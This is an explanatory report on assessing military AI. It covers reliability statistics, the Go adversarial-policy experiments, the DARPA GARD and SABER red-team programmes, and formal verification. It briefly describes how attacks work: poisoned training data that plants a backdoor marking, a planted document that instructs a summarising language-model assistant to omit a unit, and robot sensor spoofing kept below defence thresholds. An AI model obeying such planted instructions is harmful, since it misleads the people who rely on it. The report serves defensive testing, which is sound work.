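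When a test produces few or no failures, a Bayesian estimate of reliability depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore develops a version of conservative Bayesian inference in which assessors state only a limited belief, such as being 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below some target. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the lowest final confidence among all those consistent with that belief.

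Suppose the recogniser's assessors are 90 per cent sure that it makes at most 1 error in 100,000 civilian vehicles, a hundredth of what the claim allows. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of their belief sits right at the limit of 1 in 1,000, because a bad recogniser close to the limit is the hardest kind to expose. After n error-free vehicles, the probability that the recogniser meets the claim is

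(0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent confidence at about 755 vehicles, a quarter of the usual 2,995. If the assessors start out only 10 per cent sure, they need about 5,200. Zhao and colleagues found the same proportions for driverless cars. A strong prior cut RAND's figure of 275 million miles to 69 million, and a weak one raised it to 476 million. Once failures occur, the method requires many more miles than RAND's calculation. In an example with 43 deaths, showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers took 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's 5 billion.

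The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior, so someone has to justify the prior. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that a buyer who needs a million hours between failures, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system meets the requirement. They also calculated that if a developer's last eight systems all met their targets, an assessor with no other knowledge should be 90 per cent sure that the ninth will too. But that holds only if the ninth is the same kind of system as the others, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

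Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can check such a subsystem by conventional means because it need not contain any machine learning. The recogniser has no such subsystem, so its assessors would need a record of how similar recognisers have performed in similar places, and 90 per cent confidence in an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would be very hard to justify.

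The method can also carry evidence from one version of a system to the next, but more testing is needed if the assessors doubt that the new version is at least as safe. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developer then updates its software. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further driving. If they are 99 per cent sure, they need another 19 million miles, and if they are 80 per cent sure, they need 170 million, more than the first version needed in total. The last figure is so high because the assessors had independent grounds for expecting the first version to be safe, but assume only that the second is probably no worse than the first.

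More recent work examines cases where the assumptions behind the test are in doubt. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let assessors state how confident they are that successive runs depend on one another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how such doubt affects the confidence that assessors can claim after a long series of successes. If assessors have any doubt about independence, their worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls, eventually towards zero, because a very long series without errors starts to look like the product of unusually easy conditions. For the recogniser, 50,000 correct labels during a month of clear weather could be such a series.

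Salako and Muhammad also found that the level of detail in the error log matters. They considered a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. If the log records a failure without its type, the estimate of how much error-free running is needed to restore confidence after that failure can be a thousand times too low. Under one set of beliefs, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence once the type is known. These are theoretical results for an invented scenario, but recording the type takes little effort, so the recogniser's testers should log false military labels and missed military vehicles separately from the start.

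### Weighting, simulation and designed experiments

Testers can also correct for the mix of conditions instead of matching it in the test. For example, they can measure the error rates by day and at dusk separately, then weight each by the share of the mission that planners expect in those conditions. If those shares change, testers can recalculate the overall error rate without flying again. Software engineers call a description of expected use, such as these shares, an operational profile.

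Weighting assumes that the planners know the shares, that conditions within each category are alike, and that the list of categories is complete. The system may perform differently at dusk in blowing dust than in either of the conditions the testers measured. Weighting also does little to reduce the number of trials. Testers need 2,995 vehicles at dusk to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for dusk alone.

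Simulation can supply large numbers of trials. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the driverless-car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A team could render 3 million civilian vehicles and support a claim of 1 error in a million, but the claim would cover only rendered vehicles. To extend the claim to real vehicles, the team has to assume that the recogniser's error rate is the same in simulation as in the real world.

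Testers can check that assumption by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the results. However, 3,000 real vehicles are too few to check a simulated error rate of one in a million. The rendered trials may also be far from independent if they reuse a few dozen digital lorries. Simulation is more convincing as a way of finding failures, since testers can then try to reproduce each one with a real vehicle.

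In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of conditions to find out which conditions matter. Three light levels, three altitudes and two backgrounds make 18 combinations. If testers spread 2,995 vehicles evenly over them, each combination gets about 166, and an error-free result in one supports an upper limit on the error rate of only 1.8 per cent. To support a lower limit, they have to fit a statistical model across all 18, which assumes that the error rate changes smoothly and that the conditions combine in simple ways. The US Defense Department's warning about designed experiments on learned models concerns these assumptions. The design also gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones, so testers have to reweight the results with an operational profile before they quote a rate for use in the field.

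### An underwater vehicle with a learned component

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these ideas. Most of the team were at the University of Liverpool, and two members were from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which partly funded the work through a project on autonomous underwater vehicles with learned components.

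To inspect underwater equipment, the vehicle had to follow a route, recognise objects such as pipes and gas tanks, keep a safe distance from them and dock in a cage. It used a neural network called YOLOv3 to recognise the objects. The team listed what could happen if the network misclassified an object, such as a collision, and drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the highest error rate the network may have for a given tolerable accident rate. The team proposed basing the tolerable rate on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but warned that the data might not exist and urged the industry to collect them.

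Their method for estimating the network's error rate extends the day-and-dusk sum to thousands of conditions. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate how often the vehicle will meet inputs from it and how often the network mislabels random inputs within it. They multiply the two numbers and add up the results over all the cells.

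The team illustrates the weighting with a toy problem whose inputs are points on a square, divided into 250 × 250 cells. The network mislabelled 1.8 per cent of the points in an ordinary test set. Its average error rate across the cells was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by expected use raised this to 0.49 per cent, because the network made most of its mistakes near the border between the two classes, where points were also most common. The team reports an upper bound barely above 0.49 per cent, but their formula gives that result only if the figures they list as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be nearly 0.9 per cent.

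Camera images are much harder to divide into cells. One of the vehicle's images contains 196,608 numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values. The team therefore trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the pattern of use from the compressed images, and tested a random sample of cells around the images they had collected. This makes the calculation feasible, but it leaves out scenes unlike any in the collection.

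The method can reverse the ranking that an ordinary test gives. The team trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, one in the normal way and the other on pictures altered to mislead it.

| Network | Error on the ordinary test set | Error rate estimated by the cell method |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Training on altered pictures | 16.3% | 9.7% |

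A buyer using the ordinary test would choose the first network, and a buyer using the cell method would choose the second. The right choice depends on how pictures vary in real use. The cell method assumes that pictures within each cell vary as they would if their pixels were changed at random, but murky water or a dirty lens may alter them differently.

The team tested the underwater vehicle only in simulation, collecting training images in a large simulated pool and running the missions in a simulated copy of a real wave tank. Training on altered images lowered the estimated error rate, but the network's average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on the test images. The team also tried the method on a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The same kind of training cut average precision on that task from 0.99 to 0.80, and the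 team concluded that so large a loss could make the network less reliable overall.

To check the arithmetic, they applied the method to a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs, and the estimate agreed with the result of drawing 100,000 random samples. None of these experiments compared a predicted error rate with the errors a vehicle later made in service, which is the comparison a navy would most want.

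The method rests on seven stated assumptions. One is that the collected images represent future use, though the team acknowledges that developers usually collect balanced training data, with rare objects over-represented. Another concerns cells with no labelled data. In the toy problem, the method gave each of these cells the label the network predicted most often, so wherever the network was consistently wrong, the method counted it as right. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label such regions. The estimate also covers only classification, not whether the network locates an object correctly, detects it in time and tracks it.

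Even so, an estimate of this kind could be useful before a field trial. Dong and colleagues present it partly as a source for the prior that conservative Bayesian inference requires. The recogniser's assessors could use it to support their initial 90 per cent figure, then run the 755-vehicle trial. They would first need to know how often each kind of scene will occur, which Dong and colleagues list as an open problem. Dong and colleagues consider this easier for driverless cars, whose developers have millions of miles of recorded driving. Armed forces seldom have comparable data for the places where they expect to fight.

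## Testing resistance to deliberate attack

An enemy who knows about the vehicle recogniser can search for the few appearances it gets wrong and disguise its own vehicles to match them. Reliability estimates based on ordinary traffic do not cover this, so robustness to attack needs separate tests.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose the recogniser correctly labels 99.9 per cent of the 10,000 vehicles in an ordinary test. Its ten errors are all army lorries with striped tarpaulins, which it labels civilian. Such lorries are rare, so they barely affect the average. If the enemy fits striped tarpaulins to all its lorries, the recogniser will miss nearly every one. The 99.9 per cent figure is still correct for ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure how well the recogniser handles vehicles the enemy has prepared.

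Overall accuracy can also stay high during an attack. If the enemy prepares one vehicle in every hundred and the recogniser mislabels all of them, it still labels 98.9 per cent of vehicles correctly. A unit that monitored only overall accuracy might attribute the drop to the weather.

### What an attacker can do

An attacker can change a model's output by altering its inputs. For example, adding a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice can change how the model labels an image. An attacker can also alter the physical object in front of the camera. Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said that someone who knows the algorithm can sometimes design a sticker that makes it "misclassify that tank as a school bus", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

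An attacker with access to the training data can poison it with false examples. If enough training photographs of tanks with a certain marking are labelled "civilian", the recogniser may learn that anything with the marking is civilian. Researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor. Ordinary tests won't reveal it, because none of the test photographs contain the marking.

Systems built on language models, which read and write text, can also be attacked through the documents they process. Suppose an intelligence assistant searches and summarises captured documents. The enemy could plant a document containing an instruction to leave a certain unit out of the summary. The assistant receives both the document and its user's request as text, and it may follow the planted instruction instead of treating it as material to summarise.

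These attacks require different kinds of access, so testers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. For the recogniser, testers might assume that the enemy wants tanks to pass as civilian vehicles, has captured a drone and can run its software, and can paint or cover vehicles but cannot alter the training data. If the enemy instead wanted the recogniser to label buses as tanks, testers would need a different threat model and different tests.

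### Measuring resistance

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Suppose the recogniser finds 90 of 100 tanks. A team playing the enemy then disguises all 100 within the limits of the threat model, and the recogniser finds only 27, all among the original 90. The attack has hidden 63 of those 90 tanks, so its success rate is 70 per cent.

Testers can also report performance under a stated limit on the attacker. In this example, that performance is 27 tanks in 100. The figure covers only the disguises the team tried, and a better disguise within the same limit would lower it. A mathematical proof, where one is possible, guarantees a minimum performance against every attack within the limit.

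Testers can also measure how much money, time, computing power or access an attack takes. A low success rate offers little protection when each attempt takes few resources. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time, although real attempts are not independent because people learn from their failures. The prizes came to $171,800, less than $3 per success. A tank crew crossing a valley doesn't get 100 tries, so the same success rate would matter less to it.

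### What failed attacks prove

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove much less. If 500 attempts all fail, and they were a fair sample of one kind of attack, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that this kind succeeds less than about 0.6 per cent of the time (3 ÷ 500, as for error-free vehicles). The result doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, so 500 failed attempts with stickers are not evidence that an attack with a tarpaulin would fail.

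A system that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their first attacking program led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A tester could have concluded that this attack now succeeded less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But when the team trained a new attacker against the patched program, it won all 1,048 games using a different method.

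### The Go experiments

Wang and colleagues trained each attacker by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. Under their threat model, the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, and it could make only legal moves. The second attacker won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

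Searching further ahead reduced KataGo's losses but did not prevent them. At 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the attacker, so KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not predict its results against this one.

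Hiding the program from the attacker would not have been a complete defence either. Without any retraining, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against one other superhuman Go program and 3.5 per cent against another. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's method by studying its games, and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program run by somebody else. An enemy might similarly develop a disguise using its own recogniser, then try it against one it has never had access to.

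In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. The original attacker lost all 50 games in one test against the improved program. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was a later version of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. The second was a version that had gone through nine rounds in which the team trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it. The third was a Go program they built around a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the weakness.

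| Defence | Games won by a new attacker when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers won by capturing rings. The rings differed slightly in shape, but a human player would find them equally easy to handle. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

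The defences did increase the computing power needed for a successful attack. One attacker, trained with under 5 per cent of the computing power used for the nine-round version, won 81 per cent of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. The attacker that won 42 per cent of games in the table needed 26 per cent of the computing power used for the nine-round version.

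Defences tend to fail in this way because the defender has to commit first. Developers train against the attacks they know and publish good results, and then an attacker with access to the finished system looks for one they missed. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence training, which limited how many they could use. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work.

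Go should have been an easy case, since the attacker has few legal moves and nobody disputes who won. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and both sets of experiments used versions of KataGo that are now more than two years old. But *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found similar problems in programs that had learned small games, mostly simplified poker, by playing against themselves. It reports that an attacker who chose which of a program's moves to block had a clear advantage over one who blocked moves at random. The advantage grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and further training did not help the programs recover.

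*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents repeatedly revised both the attacks on a humanoid robot and its defences. The robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack, so it would have scored perfectly in an ordinary test. Without defences, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted its mission. With defences, it reached its goal in only 25 of 120 runs under attack. It succeeded in 11 of the 90 runs that used attacks that had worked against the undefended robot. It succeeded in only 14 of the 30 runs that used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, so the defences may sometimes have made things worse. Some later attacks kept their false sensor readings just below the thresholds that the defences checked.

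### Paint, nets and decoys

Laboratory studies of image recognisers often limit the attacker to small changes, for instance by requiring that no pixel's brightness change by more than 3 per cent. Because the limit is precise, a computer can search within it for the most damaging change. The correct label also stays clear, because a person would give the altered image the same label as the original. This threat model fits an enemy who has broken into a drone's video link.

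A limit on how much each pixel may change does not suit physical attacks such as painted patches, camouflage nets and decoys. A painted patch that fills 1 per cent of the image might turn black pixels white. Averaged over the whole image, that is a smaller change than altering every pixel by 3 per cent, but it breaks a 3 per cent limit. A net changes the vehicle's outline, and a decoy puts a vehicle-shaped object where there was no vehicle. It would be very hard to write a pixel limit that included every net the enemy could make and excluded those it could not. A recogniser with an excellent score against small pixel changes may therefore do badly against patches, nets and decoys.

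Laboratory results can also make attacks look more dangerous than they are. In the field, a sticker designed on a computer has to work from different heights and angles, in dust and rain, and it may look odd to the analyst watching the video. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. These results may overstate or understate the danger in military operations, so testers need to try real disguises on real vehicles.

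### GARD and its tools

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to produce defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, describes existing defences as "highly specific" and warns that common measures of robustness may have little to do with security.

GARD's main public results are tools for testers, including Armory, a testbed for running repeatable attacks on a model, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. DARPA (2021) lists poisoning, altered inputs and attempts to extract information from a model among the threats the library covers. The programme also produced a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world, and a set of deliberately simple defences for researchers to practise attacking.

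Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, DefenseScoop reported in March 2024. The programme was then winding down, and the fiscal 2025 budget request included no further money for it. DARPA's summary gives no figures for how well the defences resist new attacks, so GARD's success is clearer in testing than in defence. IBM has since worked with CDAO on an extended version of the toolbox for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*.

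### SABER and red teams

DARPA announced the second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. It aims to build a model red team, a group authorised to imitate an enemy's attacks so that the defenders can improve. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, says nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and calls the resulting risks "largely unknown".

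The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data or the links between them. The plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) combines physical, electronic and cyber attacks with attacks on the model. It includes attacks through ordinary software if they affect the AI, but not those that merely crash a computer.

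The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, and T and C are also 0.5. R is then 2. If the red team halves its costs, R rises by 20 per cent to 2.4, which is the improvement targeted in the third experiment, although the vehicle goes no slower than before. The score can therefore rise because the red team has become more efficient, even if it can do no more damage.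 For the drone, Bastian's slides define performance under attack as the mission failure rate. A successful attack would then lower the score, so the formula needs the success rate instead.

DARPA does not appear to have published results from the exercises. It was still awarding contracts in 2026, including one for $3.9 million to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

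A red team can find weaknesses that other tests miss. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes security testers who check a robot's software for familiar flaws but never try altered images. A safety board then confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable, without considering what an altered image could make the robot do. Both groups approve the robot without testing it against altered images.

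But a red team's failure to break a system is weak evidence of robustness if the team lacks the right skills. Cybersecurity red teams usually lack experience of attacking machine learning, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), while machine learning specialists may not know how a hostile state operates. *AI Integrity* recommends government-led exercises that bring the two together, but expresses uncertainty about how a red team could test for poisoning of pre-training data. A red team that reports no vulnerabilities may therefore not have tried that kind of attack.

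### Scoring against a declared threat model

Many testers would settle for a score against a declared threat model. A contract might require the recogniser to still find 80 of every 100 tanks when the enemy may cover up to a tenth of each tank with stickers and has had a copy of the software for 30 days. Evidence could refute a supplier's claim to meet that requirement. The buyer could also use the score to compare two suppliers or check whether an update had weakened the recogniser. Sofia and colleagues want European defence to establish adversarial testing by 2027 and an open benchmark for robustness by 2029.

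The objection is that an enemy need not use stickers. An enemy who learns the terms of the test can choose a different attack, and publishing a benchmark makes that easier. After the researchers attacking KataGo had patched it against the passing trick, it would have scored perfectly on a test that declared only that attack. The objection is right about what the score means in war, because testers can't turn the score into an expected failure rate. They can estimate how often a drone will meet dusk or rain, but they have no comparable way to estimate which attack an intelligent enemy will choose.

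The declaration does less harm if it limits the attacker's resources but not the method of attack. One of the three definitions of robustness that Tseng and colleagues use takes this approach, measuring how much computing power it takes to train a winning attacker. In principle, this covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but testers learn only how much computing power was needed for the least demanding attack they found, and a more inventive enemy may need less.

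The buyer could rerun a fixed set of known attacks on the recogniser after every update, and separately hire a red team that knows the defences and may use any method within its budget. Suppose that team has a captured drone, $200,000 and six weeks, and fails to hide any tanks from the recogniser. The commander then has some evidence that hiding a tank is expensive, although a different team might have done it within a week using something as cheap as a tarpaulin.

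## What formal verification can and cannot prove

Unlike red-teaming, which covers only the attacks tried, a formal proof covers every input in a stated set. The US Department of Defense presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing. But a proof needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for many of the properties a commander cares about.

### A proof worked by hand

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. In a common design, each unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with zero. Engineers call this operation a ReLU and write it max(0, total). A toy network with two inputs, two neurons and one output might look like this:

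h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

A positive y stands for the label "civilian". The claim is that y stays above 0 whenever x1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 is between 0.2 and 0.4.

The simplest proof tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and so does h1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and so does h2. Therefore y is at least the smallest h1 minus the largest h2, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is above 0, which proves the claim for every pair of inputs in the range without running the network.

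If both ranges are widened by 0.1 on each side, x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.5. The smallest h1 is then 0.4 and the largest h2 is 0.6, so the bound on y falls to −0.2 and the proof fails. The claim is still true. h1 is 0.4 only when x1 is 0.3, and h2 is 0.6 only when x1 is 0.7, so the two values cannot occur together. The interval method includes this impossible combination because it does not account for the inputs the two neurons share.

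An exact method recovers this information by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 is at least x2, both neurons are active and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.2. If x1 is smaller than x2, h2 is zero and y = x1 + x2, which is more than 0.6. The true minimum is 0.2, and the claim holds.

The toy network needed only two cases because only one neuron was undecided, meaning it could be either on or off. Each additional undecided neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 undecided neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits, so the practical problem is how to avoid checking most of them.

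### Methods for larger networks

Constraint solvers look for a counterexample, here an input in the range that makes y zero or less. They leave each neuron undecided until the search cannot continue without splitting it into cases. If they rule out every case, they have proved the claim. Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided neuron a switch that must be 0 or 1, and uses an optimiser to find the smallest y that any setting of the switches allows. Both methods give a definite answer if they finish.

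Bound propagation is faster but may end without an answer. The interval calculation above is its crudest form. Better versions carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the wide range, x1 − x2 runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and over that stretch h2 never rises above the straight line 0.75 × (x1 − x2) + 0.15. Since h1 is always x1 + x2 here, subtracting the line gives

y ≥ 0.25 × x1 + 1.75 × x2 − 0.15

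This has a minimum of 0.1, at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.1. The proof succeeds without splitting because the formula accounts for which inputs the neurons share.

| Method | Lower bound on y, narrow range | Lower bound on y, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Straight-line bounds | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The strongest current tools combine the methods in the last two rows. They compute linear bounds on a graphics processor, split a neuron's input range where the bounds are too loose, and compute the bounds again.

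Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if this label has probability p under noise of spread σ, no change to the image with a Euclidean size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A change of that size could shift one pixel value by 0.58, or shift each of the 150,528 values in a typical input image by 0.15 per cent of the brightness range.

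The theorem is exact, but testers have to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, like the earlier reliability figures. The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, not to the original classifier. To get this protection, a drone would have to run its recogniser hundreds or thousands of times on every image.

### How far the tools have come

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a constraint solver for ReLU networks. They tried it on 45 networks of 300 neurons each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "turn hard left". One property they checked was that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.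 The proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Verification tools now solve those problems easily. Researchers hold an annual contest between such tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Nearly a third of the main-track problems came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved 91 per cent of the rest.

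"Solved" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. The winner's results on some problem sets show how much the difference between these two outcomes matters.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sort small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
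| Sort small pictures into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Sort small pictures, using transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sort photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The transformers, a more intricate type of network that also underlies language models, are tiny, and their designers had already removed layers to make them easier to verify. The image-classification sets also leave out images that a simple method could verify, so the winning tool would have verified a larger share of an ordinary set of images.

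The results for the traffic-sign networks should worry the buyer of a vehicle recogniser most. Two of the three networks label more than 95 per cent of German road signs correctly, but no tool could prove for any of the chosen images that small changes to its pixels would leave the label unchanged. For 36 of the 45 problems, the winning tool found a change within the allowed limit that altered the label.

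A supplier can train a network so that proofs about it are more likely to succeed, but the network then makes more ordinary mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a tool proves that no change within the limit alters the label.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
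|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 3.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These networks were among the best available for the purpose. The normally trained network in the underwater-vehicle study classified 91.5 per cent of the same kind of pictures correctly, so a buyer who insisted on proof against changes of 3 per cent would accept about five times as many errors on unaltered pictures. That would be a poor choice for a recogniser that processes thousands of undisguised vehicles for each disguised one.

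Certified accuracy also depends partly on the tool. A wider version of the first network had slightly higher accuracy on ordinary pictures (85.4 per cent) but lower certified accuracy (60.3 per cent). The tool ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the wider network's pictures, compared with 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. Some of those pictures may be safe even though the tool did not certify them. A contract that sets a minimum certified accuracy should therefore name the tool and the time limit.

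### Rounding, cameras and faulty verifiers

A formal proof about a neural network usually treats the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Over millions of additions, such differences can push a barely positive output below zero.

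In 2026 the competition's organisers dealt with this by letting a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance when they ran the network on a fixed version of standard software. If it broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it kept its points, but the other tool's proof stood. Ladner and colleagues concede that the rule makes borderline results repeatable but not independent of the computer. Some tools can allow for rounding, but even then a proof about a 32-bit recogniser no longer applies if a supplier compresses the network to 8-bit numbers to fit a drone's processor, because the drone is running a different network.

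The tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers and the winner gave one. The tenth-placed tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the designers of that problem set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the other entrants had little chance of catching a false proof. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

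Even a flawless proof starts from the numbers a camera feeds to the network, not from the scene itself. One set of competition problems tries to cover small camera movements. Verification tools solved up to 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 1/4000 of a degree. Turning a drone's camera by that angle would shift its aim point on the ground a kilometre away by about 4 millimetres, and vibration from the drone's motor could easily shift it further.

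Researchers can make a proof cover more of the environment by attaching a second network that generates the camera's images. One set of 60 verification problems applies this method to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The image generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image that the steering network uses. Verifiers settled all 60 problems, with only four inputs to consider instead of thousands of pixels. However, the result covers only taxiways as the generator depicts them, so it does not cover snow if the generator never learned to produce images of it.

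### Properties nobody can write down

The requirement "the rudder command never exceeds 20 degrees" is easy to specify because both the command and the limit are numbers. The ACAS Xu properties are almost as easy to specify because distance, speed and angle have agreed meanings. For control problems with only a few inputs, verifiers can sometimes check every state the designers allow for, which no test programme could do.

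Formal verification cannot prove that a recogniser labels every civilian vehicle as civilian. A verifier would need a mathematical description of every pixel array that shows a civilian vehicle, from any angle, in any light, even half hidden behind a wall. Anyone who could write that description could use it to recognise vehicles without a learned model.

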